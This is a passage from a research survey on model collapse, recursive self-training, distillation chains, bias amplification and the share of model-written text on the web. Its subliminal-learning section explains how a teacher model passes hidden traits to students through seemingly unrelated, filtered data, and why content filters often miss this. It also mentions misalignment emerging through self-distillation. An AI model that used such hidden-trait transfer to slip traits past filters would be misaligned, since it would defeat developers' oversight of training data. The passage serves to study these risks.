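Dividing by $M-1$ instead of $M$ corrects the estimate and keeps the expected variance constant. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the chain still collapses. For example, suppose each generation multiplied the variance by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal chances. The average factor is 1, but one increase and one decrease together leave only 75% of the variance. With $M=100$ and the corrected estimate, a typical chain keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 generations, while a few chains with very large variances keep the average at 100%. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally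 (2024) found in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that collapse takes roughly as many generations as there are samples per generation.

Words disappear by the same process. If each generation's training text is a random sample from the word frequencies of the last, a word expected to appear once has a 37% chance of not appearing at all, and then it can't come back. In a slightly simplified version of this process, Suresh and colleagues show that a word with $\lambda$ occurrences in the original text survives $k$ generations with probability

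$$1-e^{-\lambda g_k},\qquad g_1=1,\quad g_{k+1}=1-e^{-g_k}.$$

After ten generations, $g_k$ is 0.17. A word that occurred once has a 16% chance of surviving, one that occurred ten times has an 82% chance, and one that occurred a hundred times is almost certain to survive. Common words make up most of any test text, so average performance can look good while the vocabulary shrinks.

All this comes from finite samples, which Shumailov and colleagues consider the main source of error. They also name limited models and imperfect training. A limited model cannot represent the data it learns from, as when a single bell curve has to describe two distinct groups. Without other errors, this happens only once, because the second model can represent the first one exactly. Training is imperfect when it misses the best available model even with unlimited data, and this can add a new error in every generation.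 The temperature used to generate text also has an effect, because a low one favours likely text and leaves the next generation too little of everything else to train on.

### Training only on the previous model's text

Shumailov and colleagues tested a chain of language models with OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, had it continue every 64-token passage in the training set, and fine-tuned the next model on those continuations. They ran this nine-generation chain five times. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real test text, compared with 115 for OPT-125m before fine-tuning. Training later generations without the original data raised perplexity by 20 to 28 points. When the researchers included a random 10% of the original data in every generation, performance degraded only slightly.

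Even the later models therefore predicted Wikipedia text better than a model that had never trained on it, but the text they generated was poor. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Over the generations, the models' output lost variety, as more of it was text to which the first model assigned high probability. It also picked up new errors, including text that the first model would almost never have produced.

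Part of this loss comes from the way the models generated text. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation and so favours common phrases. They also prompted every generation with real passages, which reduces the loss. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, reran the experiment with ordinary sampling at temperature 1 and no real prompts, and measured rare words separately. The first model's perplexity was 47.

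| Real text in each generation's training data | Perplexity after ten generations | Rare words still in the training text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 102 | 59% |
| 10% | 68 | 69% |
| 30% | 56 | 81% |
| 50% | 52 | 89% |

Perplexity levelled off instead of climbing in chains that used any share of real text, but a chain with 30% real text still lost about a fifth of its rare words.

Random sampling of words alone would have left only 33% of the rare words in the chain without real text. The chain kept more, and Le thinks this is likely because every generation started again from OPT's pretrained weights, which hold rare words that the chain's own text had lost. A simpler model, which predicts words by counting three-word sequences and has no pretrained weights, was trained on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and then on its own output. It kept 20% of its rare words after twelve generations,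 exactly the share expected from random sampling alone. Most experiments on large models restart each generation from pretrained weights, so they may understate what a chain would lose if each student learned everything from its teacher.

Le also tested passing weights from one generation to the next, using 2,000 fictional facts. Models that inherited weights kept more of the facts when these stayed the same, but gave more outdated answers when the facts changed between generations.

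### Keeping the old data

In the worst of these chains, new text replaces all earlier text. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that this is unrealistic because old pages stay on the internet when models add new ones. They compared replacing data with accumulating it, in which case each model trains on the original data plus everything written since.

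In linear regression, the difference can be worked out exactly. Each generation adds $T$ examples with $d$ input features and noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The error of the $n$-th model is

$$E_{\text{replace}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\,n,\qquad E_{\text{accumulate}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^n\frac1{i^2}\le\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}.$$

When new data replace old data, each generation adds the full error from its own noise. When data accumulate, the noise from generation $i$ enters only one of $i$ equal batches, so it shifts the fitted model by $1/i$ as much and adds $1/i^2$ as much squared error. The sum of the $1/i^2$ terms never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. *Universality of the $\pi^2/6$ Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the result beyond linear regression.

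Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained chains of small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Since accumulating data gives later models more to train on, they added a control in which each model trained on just as much text, all of it from the previous model. The table compares the formula with results from a 9-million-parameter GPT-2 model, whose loss in the first generation was 1.82.

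| Training data | Regression error in generation 10, as a multiple of the first | GPT-2 loss in generation 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest model's text only | 10.0 | 2.39 |
| Latest model's text only, in growing amounts | 2.9 | 2.18 |
| Original data and all later text | 1.5 | 1.74 |

With replacement, the loss reached 2.91 by generation 10. At a temperature of 0.3, it reached 5.82 in four generations. The largest model, with about 125 million parameters, had its loss rise from 1.71 to 2.23 with replacement and fall to 1.59 with accumulation.

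The falling loss under accumulation doesn't show that the models' stories were as useful as new original ones. Later models trained on several times as much text, and the first model may have had too little training. TinyStories is also an odd example of real data, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote it, so the first generation was already a student of those models.

Even when error stays bounded, it can exceed that of a model that never trained on synthetic text. In the regression formula, the limit is 64% above the first model's error. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that the final model in an accumulating chain performs worse than one trained purely on real data. Rare features can also fade. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators on photographs of faces, accumulating data slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The generated faces still varied in major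 features such as gender, but glasses and accessories largely disappeared.

Sampling temperature may also matter. *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning* (2026) tested accumulation with a small language model of an older design. The model's loss rose by about 0.0001 per generation at temperature 1, but by 0.0087 at temperature 0.7. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw no rise even at 0.3. However, they ran that accumulating chain for just four generations, and the benefit of the growing dataset could have hidden a small effect.

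### A fixed share of synthetic data

A seemingly opposite result came from Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*. They announced that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. Their analysis covers a single round of training on a mixture of real and synthetic data. For a simple linear model with $d$ features and $T$ examples, the error is approximately

$$E\approx\sigma^2\frac dT+p^2c^2,$$

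where $p$ is the synthetic share and $c^2$ measures how far the rule behind the synthetic labels differs from the true one. More data shrinks the first term but leaves the second alone, so the error eventually stops falling.

If $\sigma^2$ and $c^2$ are both 1, a synthetic share of 1% adds an error of 0.0001, and the ordinary error falls to that level only with 10,000 examples per feature. A share of 50% adds 0.25, which equals the ordinary error at four examples per feature. The 1% result is correct for unlimited data, but in many practical cases other errors would be far larger.

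The two studies are compatible because they address different questions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues show that the error need not grow with the number of generations, while Dohmatob and colleagues show that more data from a consistently flawed source, like the teacher that labels every Pomeranian a cat, won't reduce the error to zero.

Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models on children's stories, using a 124-million-parameter model to generate the synthetic text. Moderate shares of synthetic text slowed improvement. They expect improvement to plateau eventually, but the runs were too short to show this. Among models trained only on synthetic text, deeper ones did better with fewer than 10 billion tokens and worse with more than 30 billion. A larger student has more capacity to learn its teacher's errors if it trains for long enough.

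### What counts as collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Some count any rise in average error as collapse, while others require a catastrophic or unlimited rise. Others concern the loss of variance or rare data, the appearance of invented data, or a weaker benefit from adding data. In one experiment from 2023, a face generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The experimenters called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that the model had avoided collapse, since the error had stopped rising.

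Even the bell-curve example is ambiguous. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the average distance from the original curve grows without limit. This happens because the mean drifts and, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, not because the variance shrinks. The unlimited growth also depends on using the corrected variance estimate. With plain maximum likelihood, the variance shrinks fast enough that the mean's expected squared drift never exceeds the original variance.

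Schaeffer and colleagues think the popular fear of useless future models is unfounded. In the word-sampling model, the number of generations before only one word is left grows in proportion to the amount of text. With a quadrillion tokens of text in the world, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. But in the same model, more than a third of the words that occur only once vanish in the first generation. Schaeffer and colleagues accept this distinction, forecasting that average error won't rise catastrophically but that rare data will be lost to an unknown extent.

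They base the first forecast on pretraining, where developers keep their old data and add to it. A distillation chain can be closer to the replacement setting, because a developer who passes one skill from model to model may train each student only on the previous model's answers. Anything missing from those answers must then come from the student's pretraining. Schaeffer was also a lead author of the accumulation study, so the two papers are not independent opinions on how realistic accumulation is.

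### Improvement before decline

Testing a chain after only a few generations can be misleading. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B for ten generations, each time fine-tuning the original base model on 50,000 passages from the previous generation. The correlation between how similar sentences were in meaning and how similar they were in grammatical form rose to 0.47 in the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Linguists have seen a similar process when people learn an artificial language from one another. The language first becomes more regular, then degenerates when the learners don't need to communicate with it.

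The initial rise could have come from removing noise in untidy web text, so Guo and colleagues repeated the test with artificial text that was perfectly regular from the start. The score still rose slightly, from 0.52 to 0.54, before dropping to 0.33. Keeping only the 70% of passages in each generation that a larger model rated as most useful for tasks such as answering questions prevented the decline, but keeping a random 70% didn't. The team's usual sampling settings excluded the least likely tokens at every step, so the sampling itself caused some of the loss of rare forms.

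Specialised knowledge can degrade too. *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering* (2026) compared a chain of models trained on its own answers with models trained on the original human data in every generation. The chain's answers named diseases and chemicals less accurately, and the supplied research text supported fewer of those answers.

*Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) generated new computer tasks from earlier ones over 15 rounds. The tasks became less varied but still covered a wide range of work. The typical similarity between a task and its closest neighbour in the same round rose from 0.223 to 0.464, and the share of original seed tasks with surviving descendants fell from 98% in the second round to 60% in the last.

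### Chains of diffusion language models

Han (2026), in *Sampler Drift and Learning Error in Self-Distilled Masked Diffusion Language Models*, ran one of the few experiments in which each student of a large language model became the next teacher and also passed on its weights. The chains began with LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, diffusion language models that start with a row of blanks and fill in several at a time, which is faster than writing one token after another.

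Filling blanks in parallel creates an error that even perfect training can't remove. Suppose a two-word gap should contain "New York" half the time and "Los Angeles" half the time. A model that draws both words at once, independently, will write "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. A student trained on this text learns to produce these combinations too. In a related result, *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) proves that, for diffusion models that generate continuous data such as images, cutting the generation process short is enough to make a chain drift away from the real data.

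In each of four rounds, Han's models answered 2,000 grade-school mathematics questions from GSM8K and then trained on their own answers. The table shows results with the usual method, which keeps the tokens the model is most confident about. Similarity measures the overlap between answers, so higher values mean less variety.

| Chain | Single-sample accuracy, before and after | Similarity of answers, before and after |
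|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, first run | 61.2% → 50.1% | 0.62 → 0.73 |
| LLaDA, second run | 61.2% → 39.5% | 0.62 → 0.72 |
| Dream | 41.5% → 30.3% | 0.43 → 0.62 |
| LLaDA, correct answers only | 61.2% → 65.2% | 0.62 → 0.80 |

The filtered chain had the highest accuracy and the least variety. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have considered it a success, and it may be one for grade-school mathematics. But the four-point gain comes from a single run and could be due to chance, since the two unfiltered LLaDA runs differ by more than ten points.

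Han tested real data with a different method, which fills blanks in random order and gives much worse answers from the start. Four rounds of training lowered LLaDA's accuracy from 13.5% to 3.0%. Accuracy still fell to 3.2% when half of each round's training data was "real", meaning answers written one token at a time by the original LLaDA rather than by people. This data preserved much of the statistical connection between neighbouring words, but the model still placed the end-of-answer marker far too early. The experiment doesn't show what effect human text would have had, or whether real data would help with the usual method.

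For the first round with random order, Han separated the effect of parallel sampling from that of training. Each accounted for about half of the shift in the end marker in both models, so better sampling alone would not have stopped the drift.

### How few real chains there are

Very few experiments follow a chain in which each student teaches the next, and those that do are small. The largest models in the chains above have 8 billion parameters, and most chains ran for ten generations or fewer. Nearly all use copies of one model, often restarted from the same pretrained weights. None passes an ability from a frontier model through a series of students of different sizes and designs, as could happen when developers train on one another's models. In the simplified theoretical model of *Information-Theoretic Reliability--Safety Bounds and Finite-Alignment Dynamics in AI Knowledge Distillation*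 (2026), a chain whose students all restart from the same point settles at a stable level instead of declining forever.

Two other recent experiments on distillation chains measure something other than accuracy. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) tracks a personality-like trait through ten generations of Qwen2.5-7B. Most of the loss came in the first step, and the later decline was so slow that ten generations were too few to tell whether the trait would ever vanish. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, 2026) studies whether models keep refusing harmful requests.

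Chains can also improve when each generation receives correct answers from outside the chain. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model wrote programs, an interpreter ran them to get the correct outputs, and the next generation trained on the results. Accuracy roughly doubled on a test of 889 held-out programs.

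## Experiments on inherited errors, biases and hidden traits

A student that outscores its teacher can still copy some of the teacher's errors, along with biases and preferences that an accuracy score doesn't measure. The score also doesn't show where the student's mistakes come from.

### Which mistakes a student copies

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, tested whether on-policy distillation passes on a mistake deliberately trained into the teacher. The models had to score eight items, such as products found by a shopping search, and return the scores as a list. The researchers fine-tuned each teacher on data in which about a fifth of the lists lacked the last score. The teachers then stopped one item early in about 20% of their answers, which the students almost never did. The table shows how much the students' error rates rose in 42 training steps for each direction of the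 divergence.

| Student and teacher | Teacher's error rate | Rise with forward divergence | Rise with reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters | 19.4% | 13.4 points | under 0.05 points |
| Llama 3, 3 and 8 billion | 21.8% | 19.6 points | 0 |
| Olmo 3, 7 and 32 billion | 20.8% | 23.4 points | 0 |

The reverse divergence holds back this mistake for the same reason that it kept Tang and Yang's students from learning new facts: the student gives it almost no probability at the start. If the student makes the mistake with probability $p$ and the teacher with probability $q$, one training step shifts the student's log-odds of making it in proportion to

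$$q-p\ \text{(forward)},\qquad p(1-p)\left(\log\frac{q}{1-q}-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)\ \text{(reverse)}.$$

With $q=0.2$ and $p=0.0007$, the forward push is almost 50 times as strong as the reverse push. Li, Jiang and colleagues tested this explanation on two pairs of models by strengthening the reverse push at this one decision until it matched the forward push. The students then learned the mistake. But the formula doesn't predict how fast they learn it, because a model's parameters also respond to everything else in the training text.

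The reverse divergence may only delay the mistake, since both divergences are lowest when the student copies the teacher exactly. In runs five times as long, 3 of 8 Qwen3 students came to make the mistake as often as the teacher. Students that already made it occasionally picked it up much more easily. A Qwen3 student that initially made it in 0.11% of its answers reached at least half the teacher's rate within 42 steps. Reward extrapolation, which pushes the student past the teacher, can also lead the student to make a mistake more often than the teacher does. One student's rate rose from 1.3% to about 20% with ordinary on-policy distillation and to nearly 50% with $\lambda=1.4$.

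Standard tests can miss such a mistake because they often have the model always pick the most probable token. A student that stops early in 20% of its sampled answers may never do so under that setting. In this kind of test, the Qwen3 students' scores stayed nearly perfect, but the Llama and Olmo students' scores fell.

Natural mistakes are harder to trace, but Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026), in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, counted them in a particle-physics task. The models had to tell jets (sprays of particles from a collision) produced by top quarks from background jets. The researchers distilled six teachers into five small students and set every model to accept half of the real top-quark jets. The table shows how many of roughly 200,000 background jets one student wrongly accepted, with and without the strongest teacher.

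| Background jets | Student trained alone | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher correctly rejects | 303 | 100 |
| Teacher wrongly accepts | 211 | 235 |
| Total | 514 | 335 |

Distillation removed about 200 mistakes and added 24. In all 30 teacher-student pairs, copied mistakes increased, but other mistakes fell by more. When two teachers disagreed about a background jet, a student was more likely to accept it if its own teacher did. All five students of the weakest teacher surpassed it overall, yet each repeated more of its mistakes than the same student trained without a teacher. The students also learned from true labels, which probably limited the copying.

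### Distorted uncertainty

A student that memorises one sampled answer per question can also become more certain than its teacher. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) distilled GPT-2 into the smaller DistilGPT2 on biomedical questions and found that the students' answers varied noticeably less than the teacher's.

Their other results are less clear. In a second experiment with the same two models, the students' answers varied slightly more than the teacher's. Simple classifiers trained only on the teacher's top answers were about as uncertain as the teacher. So distillation doesn't always make a student overconfident. The effect probably depends on how much the student memorises individual answers instead of pooling answers to similar questions.

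Training on several answers per question seems to help. With five answers instead of one, the average similarity between the students' answers and the reference answers rose from 0.319 to 0.353, where 1 indicates the same meaning. The students' variation also tracked the teacher's more closely, with $R^2$ rising from 0.071 to 0.138. These improvements are small, and the students also had more text to learn from.

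### How small biases grow

Researchers who study the evolution of language use a model called iterated learning, in which each learner studies examples from the previous learner and then produces examples for the next. Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007 that a chain of ideal Bayesian learners converges to their prior, which is what they believed before seeing any examples. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) builds on this result to measure language models' priors.

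For example, suppose a language has two word orders, A and B, and every speaker uses their preferred order in 80% of sentences. The first speaker prefers B. Each learner starts out 60% confident that A is the preferred order, then hears two sentences from the previous speaker. The table shows the probability that a learner ends up preferring A.

| Generation | Learners choose in proportion to their beliefs | Learners always choose the likelier order |
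|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 36% |
| 2 | 43% | 58% |
| 5 | 58% | 83% |
| 10 | 60% | 89% |

Learners who choose an order in proportion to their beliefs eventually return to the 60% they started with, regardless of the first speaker's preference. Learners who always choose the more likely order turn a 60% leaning into a 90% one, because they pick A whenever they hear one sentence of each kind. Generating training text at a low temperature can amplify a language model's biases in a similar way.

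More examples per generation slow the drift towards the prior. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) describes a simple language model in which learners given a fixed number of examples soon stop learning anything new, and shows that gradually increasing the number of examples can prevent this.

Neural networks can amplify slight biases too. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a simulation by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik with 300 generations of ten small networks. The networks learned expressions like "more than five", which stay true as the number grows, slightly more easily than expressions like "an even number of". The chain started from random meanings and came to produce expressions of the easier kind.

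In language models, the bias can be stylistic. Verb forms in English, German and Turkish became more regular over Guo and colleagues' ten-generation chains, as the same base model's built-in preferences acted on the text in each generation.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether gender bias grows as a model repeatedly trains on its own output. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. Then, in each of five rounds, the model wrote biographies and was trained on them. The bias test gave the model a real biography and two related professions, such as nurse and physician. The gap score measures how much the model's recognition of professions differed between men's and women's biographies, with zero meaning no difference. Before the first round, the gap was 13.2 and the model scored 42.1% on MMLU,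 a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Prompt for each new biography | Model in each round | Gap after round 1 | Gap after round 5 | MMLU after round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of a real biography | Continued from last round | 15.8 | 19.4 | 32.1% |
| Opening of a real biography | Restarted | 17.5 | 17.9 | 39.1% |
| Three real examples | Continued from last round | 16.4 | 13.5 | 24.6% |
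| Three real examples | Restarted | 16.4 | 18.9 | 37.3% |

In the chain with the largest final gap, the model became better at recognising female nurses and male professors. The gap widened in all four chains in the first round, while MMLU scores fell by less than two points. This supports Proskurina and colleagues' claim that bias can grow before general ability declines.

The later rounds are harder to interpret. The gap sometimes moved by about four points from one round to the next, so chance could explain some of the differences. In the chain whose gap returned almost to its starting value, MMLU accuracy had dropped to the level of guessing, and a model may treat men and women more alike just because it guesses more. Proskurina and colleagues cite improving perplexity as a sign that the models remained healthy, but they measured it on each round's own training text, which may just have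 become easier to predict.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student can pick up a trait from data with no visible relation to it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the best-known experiment from that work in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They prompted Qwen2.5-7B to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They filtered out every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the animal prompt, and asked it about its favourite animal. When the teacher was prompted to love wolves, the share of the student's answers that mentioned a wolf rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% with the model's default system prompt.

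Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when teacher and student started from the same model, and they proved a theorem that helps explain why. Suppose one small training step $\delta$ turns the starting model into a teacher that likes wolves. For any set of inputs, let $J$ describe how the model's outputs change with its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by about $J\delta$. If the student starts from the same parameters and takes a small step towards the teacher's outputs, under squared error, its parameters move in proportion to $J^\top J\delta$. This movement never points away from the teacher's step, because

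$$\delta\cdot(J^\top J\delta)=\|J\delta\|^2\ge 0 .$$

Learning to match the teacher on numbers therefore increases the student's preference for wolves, or at least does not reduce it. If the two models start from different parameters, the student's $J$ belongs to a different network and the guarantee does not hold. The theorem explains the direction of the effect but not its size, and it assumes a single small step and access to the teacher's full outputs, whereas the experiment used many steps on sampled, filtered text.

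Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They mostly used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices, whose size depends on their rank. The wolf share was 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256, and the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also largely disappeared when they removed the default system prompt at test time. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that some preferences, such as one for raccoons, can't be induced by adding a fixed direction to the model's internal activity, and that students did not learn these preferences from the teacher's data either.

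Later experiments show that subliminal learning also occurs without LoRA. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found that students trained on numbers still showed the teacher's trait at LoRA rank 256, and that students with all weights fine-tuned still drew cats more often than the original model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also found the effect with full fine-tuning. They then used small pretrained models with no chat training to test whether teacher and student need a common origin. The table shows the rise in the probability that a student trained on numbers names the teacher's animal.

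| Relation between teacher and student | Students that beat every control student | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

The teacher and student therefore don't need to share a starting point, but the effect is much stronger when they do. In one of the two model families, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability.

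The preference also passed through on-policy distillation with the reverse divergence, although rare mistakes spread slowly in *ErrOPD*. Li, Jiang and colleagues suggest that such traits spread through choices the student makes often, where the reverse divergence has a strong effect.

These experiments mostly concern favourite animals, trees and colours. According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that these traits are simple and that the transfer of more complex traits needs further study.

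### What a content filter can stop

A content filter works best when a bad example is recognisable on its own. A program can count the items in a list and discard any answer that has only seven, so a student trained on the remaining answers wouldn't learn from them to stop early. In on-policy distillation, the same filter has almost nothing to remove, because the student writes complete lists and the mistake comes from the teacher's probabilities. A developer would need to check the student's sampled answers after training. To catch a misclassified jet, the filter would need the right answer for comparison.

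Filters can remove openly sexist sentences, but much bias is visible only across a whole dataset. For example, a model may write too many biographies of female nurses, even though each one is acceptable on its own. Correcting this requires changing the mix of examples, just as restoring a teacher's uncertainty requires several answers per question.

Subliminal learning is the hardest of these effects to filter. Tang, Anand and Paulo replaced every number in the training lists with a random one, preserving only how often the teacher's lists began with each number. Between 40% and 92% of the effect remained in one family of models, and between 5% and 36% in another, though no single list would look suspicious. In larger chat models, shuffling the teacher's numbers across answers removed most of the effect, so in those models it depends more on the order of the numbers.

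In their on-policy experiments, Tang and colleagues screened the text for the animal and related words, but the preference still passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Also removing animal names from the teacher's probabilities sharply reduced the effect, but didn't eliminate it when teacher and student came from the same model. Such filtering also requires the developer to know which trait to look for. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students also acquired preferences related to the teacher's, and that these often increased more in the student than the teacher's own preference did.

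Using a student from a different model family weakens the transfer of hidden traits through numbers, but doesn't reliably prevent it through ordinary prose. Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered natural-language text.

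## Measurements of model-written text in web training data

In unintended distillation, a developer trains a model on a rival model's output without meaning to. For example, someone might ask ChatGPT how to descale a kettle and post the answer on a blog. A crawler, a program that downloads public web pages, then copies the post into an archive such as Common Crawl, which many developers use. When another company pretrains a model on that archive, the model learns to predict the post token by token, using the same loss as deliberate imitation. The developer didn't choose the teacher or the question, and the post is a tiny part of a mixture of text by people and many models.

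If models wrote only 1% of a training set of 30 trillion tokens, the set would contain 300 billion model-written tokens, 2,000 times as many as Gudibande and colleagues used in their largest imitation run. But people probably post mostly the models' finished answers, without the long reasoning behind them.

### How detector errors distort a low share

To estimate how much of the web's text is model-written, researchers run a detector on a sample of pages. One detector, Pangram, is a classifier trained on labelled examples. Another, Binoculars, uses a pair of language models to measure how predictable a text is.

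Suppose models wrote 1% of 10,000 pages, and a detector flags all 100 of those but also 2% of the human-written pages. It flags 100 + 198 = 298 pages, so the estimate is about 3%, or about three times the true share, and people wrote two thirds of the flagged pages. If models had written 25% of the pages, the same detector would flag 2,500 + 150 = 2,650, and the estimate of 26.5% would be nearly right.

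At high shares, the pages that a detector misses matter more. If it flags a fraction $s$ of model-written pages and a fraction $f$ of human-written ones, and the true share is $m$, the flagged share is

$$F=sm+f(1-m),\qquad\text{so}\qquad m=\frac{F-f}{s-f}.$$

With $f=0.02$ and $s=0.725$, a true share of 25% would be measured as 19.6%. Researchers can use the second formula to correct an estimate if they know the error rates on real web pages, not just on test texts.

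### New pages and whole crawls

Models write a larger share of newly published text than of whole crawls, which also contain old pages. For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled pages by the date the Internet Archive first saved them. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing firm Graphite, covers only articles and lists.

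*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of whole crawls, covering 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 English pages from each of 49 snapshots. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan and colleagues, 2026) classified 117,069 whole sites and counted those whose prose is mostly model-written. The other studies also count pages that a model only edited, except Graphite's, which counts only articles that are mostly model-written.

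| Study | Latest sample | Detector | Human text wrongly flagged | Model text missed | Model-written share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, first half of 2025 | Pangram v3 | None in small tests | Text from two older models, but none from chat models, in small tests | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | Average of Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero | 1.4% to 1.8% | 0.1% to 2.0% | 50% |
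| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | Open Pangram | About 1% | Not reported | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | Open Pangram, plus Binoculars for English | 4.5% on English-only pages, 28.5% on bilingual ones (Open Pangram) | 27.5% in English, 63.7% in other languages (Open Pangram) | 24%, after correction |
| He, Govindan and colleagues | English sites, January to July 2026 | Binoculars, on 15 pages per site | 0.12% of sites | About 2% of sites | 20.9% of sites |

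Dolezal and colleagues tested the detector on only 20 human-written and 20 model-written texts for each range of lengths. A detector that wrongly flags 10% of human text would still make no errors on 20 human-written texts 12% of the time. The detector also classified almost no pages from before ChatGPT's release as model-written, which is better evidence of a low false-positive rate. Graphite ran the same kind of check on 15,700 articles from before the release. Its previous study used a detector that wrongly flagged 4.2% of human text, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), and put the model-written share 3.3 points higher on average.

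Visokay and colleagues show that a detector's test results can carry over poorly to real web pages. They set Open Pangram to flag 1% of human text in a test collection, then ran it on crawls from before 2022, when models had written very little of the web. It flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones, often on the same sites, probably because of page templates. A newer commercial version of Pangram flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022, which supports treating Open Pangram's flags as errors. The corrected estimate of 24% may still be slightly too low, because the two detectors tend to miss the same model-written texts.

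Visokay and colleagues' estimate for English-only pages is 32.8%, more than three times the 10% that Bestvater and colleagues reported a month earlier, although both teams used Open Pangram. Different samples may explain much of the gap. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, about 42% of those in the archive. If Open Pangram flagged none of these short pages, Bestvater and colleagues' 10% would correspond to about 17% of the longer ones. Correcting for a 1% false positive rate and a 27.5% false negative rate gives about 23%. The teams also extracted text differently and used different cut-offs for flagging a page.

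Bestvater and colleagues found a much higher share, 35%, among pages dated after ChatGPT's release. But only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and Pew Research Center, which published the study, cautions that dated pages aren't a random subset of the web.

He, Govindan and colleagues reduced errors by pooling pages from the same site. Their method missed 15.2% of model-written sites when it used one page per site, compared with 1.5% when it used 15. Pooling does not remove errors that a site's pages share. For example, the method wrongly flagged a site that hosts the Bible, because that text appears so often in training data that it is highly predictable to language models. He, Govindan and colleagues consider their 20.9% a lower bound, since Binoculars misses much of the text written by the newest models.

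Graphite found that the model-written share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found that the share in whole crawls has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. Both can be true because articles are only one kind of page, and the share in a crawl can keep rising as new text is added to old, even if the share in new text is steady.

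A training set can contain a much smaller share of model-written text than the crawl it came from. Visokay and colleagues found model-written text on 11.6% of pages from the most linked-to sites and 27.5% of pages from the least linked-to ones. The share was about 6% on .edu and .gov sites and 29.5% on .com sites. A developer who favours well-known sites or older crawls will collect less of it. Old human text also remains available, so pretraining is closer to accumulating data than to replacing it.

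The model-written pages that remain may still reduce variety. Dolezal and colleagues found that such pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were, and more than twice as positive in tone. They found no significant link between the share of model-written text and the rate of factual errors.

### DeepSeek's statement about its crawl

DeepSeek acknowledged possible unintended distillation in its peer-reviewed paper on R1, which *Nature* published in 2025. DeepSeek wrote that it had trained V3-Base, the base model for R1, only on ordinary web pages and e-books, without adding synthetic data. It added that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI models, and that V3-Base may have learned from them. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* reproduces the statement.

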